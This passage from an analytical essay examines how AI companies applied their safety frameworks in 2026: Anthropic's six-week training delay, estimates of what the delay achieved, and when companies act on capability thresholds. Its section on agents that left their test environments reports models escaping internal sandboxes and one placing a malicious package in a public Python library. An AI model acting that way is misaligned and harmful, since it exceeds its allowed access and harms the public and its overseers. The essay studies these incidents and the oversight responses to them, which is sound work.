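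The essay describes two other delays. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It had also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quotes both passages and seems to have confused these delays with the delay to training.

Anthropic also announced that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It would also try out a rule barring a new model from helping to develop its successors for the first 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

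### The framework or the company's discretion?

Amodei said the delay to training was a proactive decision and denied that any safety or security incident had caused it. Nolan mentions rumours at the time that Anthropic had found a way to break some encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. Such a discovery is a good reason to worry about who might steal the next model, even though it is not an incident in Amodei's sense.

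The framework probably influenced the decision. By November, Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it might soon cross its threshold, and METR had just publicly said much the same. Anthropic promises in its policy that it "would strongly consider" a pause in such circumstances. A company without a defined threshold might have noticed the acceleration later or worried about it less.

But the framework did not require the delay. Amodei cites no threshold or rule when he describes it. Anthropic "decided" that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than the one it had then, so the company set a new requirement and held itself to it. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei calls the company's measures voluntary and unilateral. Appendix A probably did not compel the delay either, because it applies mainly when Anthropic has a significant lead, and Amodei notes that the leading American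 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay to general release looks closer to a duty. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its filters against known biological and chemical weapons, and releasing a stronger model with filters too weak for it would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. But Amodei measured the classifiers against Anthropic's own view of what was needed, a standard that "we believe" more capable models require.

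Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first public version of the prospectus, in October, as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone. Within about a month, the company delayed its own training. Companies using their discretion are therefore sometimes more cautious than their written commitments suggest. They can drop that caution just as easily, and if Anthropic started training in January with its security unchanged, it is hard to see which rule it would have broken.

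### How much the delay achieved

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland (2026) is a member of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how quickly AI will advance. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use what they find when training begins.

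By the same model, the 14-day waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and nobody can check them yet. But the reasoning behind the ranking is sound, because a waiting period interrupts the process the threshold is about, in which models improve their successors.

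Lifland's estimates cover only time. A six-week delay could still be very valuable if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, since anyone who stole the model would gain all of the company's progress. The value of the delay therefore depends on the security work, which outsiders cannot yet assess.

They can't easily verify the delay either. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would expose such a pretence. METR's embedded staff could perhaps check. Anthropic also has shareholders now, who could sue if it gave a false account of its training schedule.

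The delay did not visibly hurt the company, whose shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of regulation or fewer accidents, or they may have had other reasons to buy. The rise at least weakens the assumption that investors will always punish a company for waiting.

Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and would prefer the law to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would require something like Anthropic's decision in November, and an authority that does not sell the model would enforce it. Lifland's group supports letting the government block models in this way but would rather limit the computing power available for AI research. It doubts that anyone can currently judge well enough whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

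### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, the companies had to deal with harm that had already happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own a week later. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that Claude Mythos 5 had also placed a malicious package in a public library of Python software. According to Johnson, models from Google, Meta and other companies were also known by the end of the summer to have escaped internal test environments.

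The tests were the kind that frameworks call for. To learn how well a model can hack, testers have to give it real tools and relax some of its restraints, which makes the testing itself dangerous. Most frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do and include much less about what might go wrong during testing.

Anthropic disclosed the cases quickly once it knew of them, but it found them only by searching its old test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Legal reporting deadlines would not prevent such a delay, because they start only when a company learns of an incident. A company that doesn't examine its logs therefore owes no report. A duty to review test runs promptly would probably achieve more than a shorter reporting deadline.

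In response to the incidents, Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Its September system card attributes the higher estimate to the disclosures. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra both prompted its plan to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. Since the two happened within a few weeks of each other, it is impossible to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

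Outsiders also responded to the incidents faster than they had to any test result. Within months the Commission had begun its inquiries, and six companies had promised President Trump they would prevent unintended hacking. A score near a threshold rarely attracts such attention, because people dispute its meaning and nobody has been harmed.

### When companies act

The companies acted most readily when they had a countermeasure prepared and could still sell the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 with new filters, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, all without proof that the models were dangerous. This is a real achievement of the frameworks, because the filters were expensive and blocked some harmless questions, and it is doubtful that both companies would have built them so early without thresholds to prepare for.

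Companies were slower to declare a threshold crossed when they had no adequate countermeasure or when the consequences were more awkward. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons when it lacked the security it recommended for that threshold, and it described its research as just short of a doubling for as long as the estimates allowed. The evidence about automated research is harder to interpret than the evidence about biology, so self-interest may not explain the whole difference. But Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason to wait, although uncertainty had been a reason to act on Opus 4.

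OpenAI's response to Astra is an important exception. The company paused some of its work before it had finished defining the necessary safeguards, and then confirmed that the model had crossed the higher threshold. Its framework explicitly required a halt at that level, while Anthropic's had no such requirement for automated research. One case can't prove that the wording caused the pause, especially since OpenAI had just suffered a public breach, but the wording gave staff who wanted a pause an explicit rule to cite.

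No company in these cases abandoned a model because of a threshold. The pauses were limited, and each company that imposed one also decided what would end it. These are only the cases that companies disclosed or outsiders noticed. A less open company that crossed a threshold and did nothing would not appear among them, so the public record probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.
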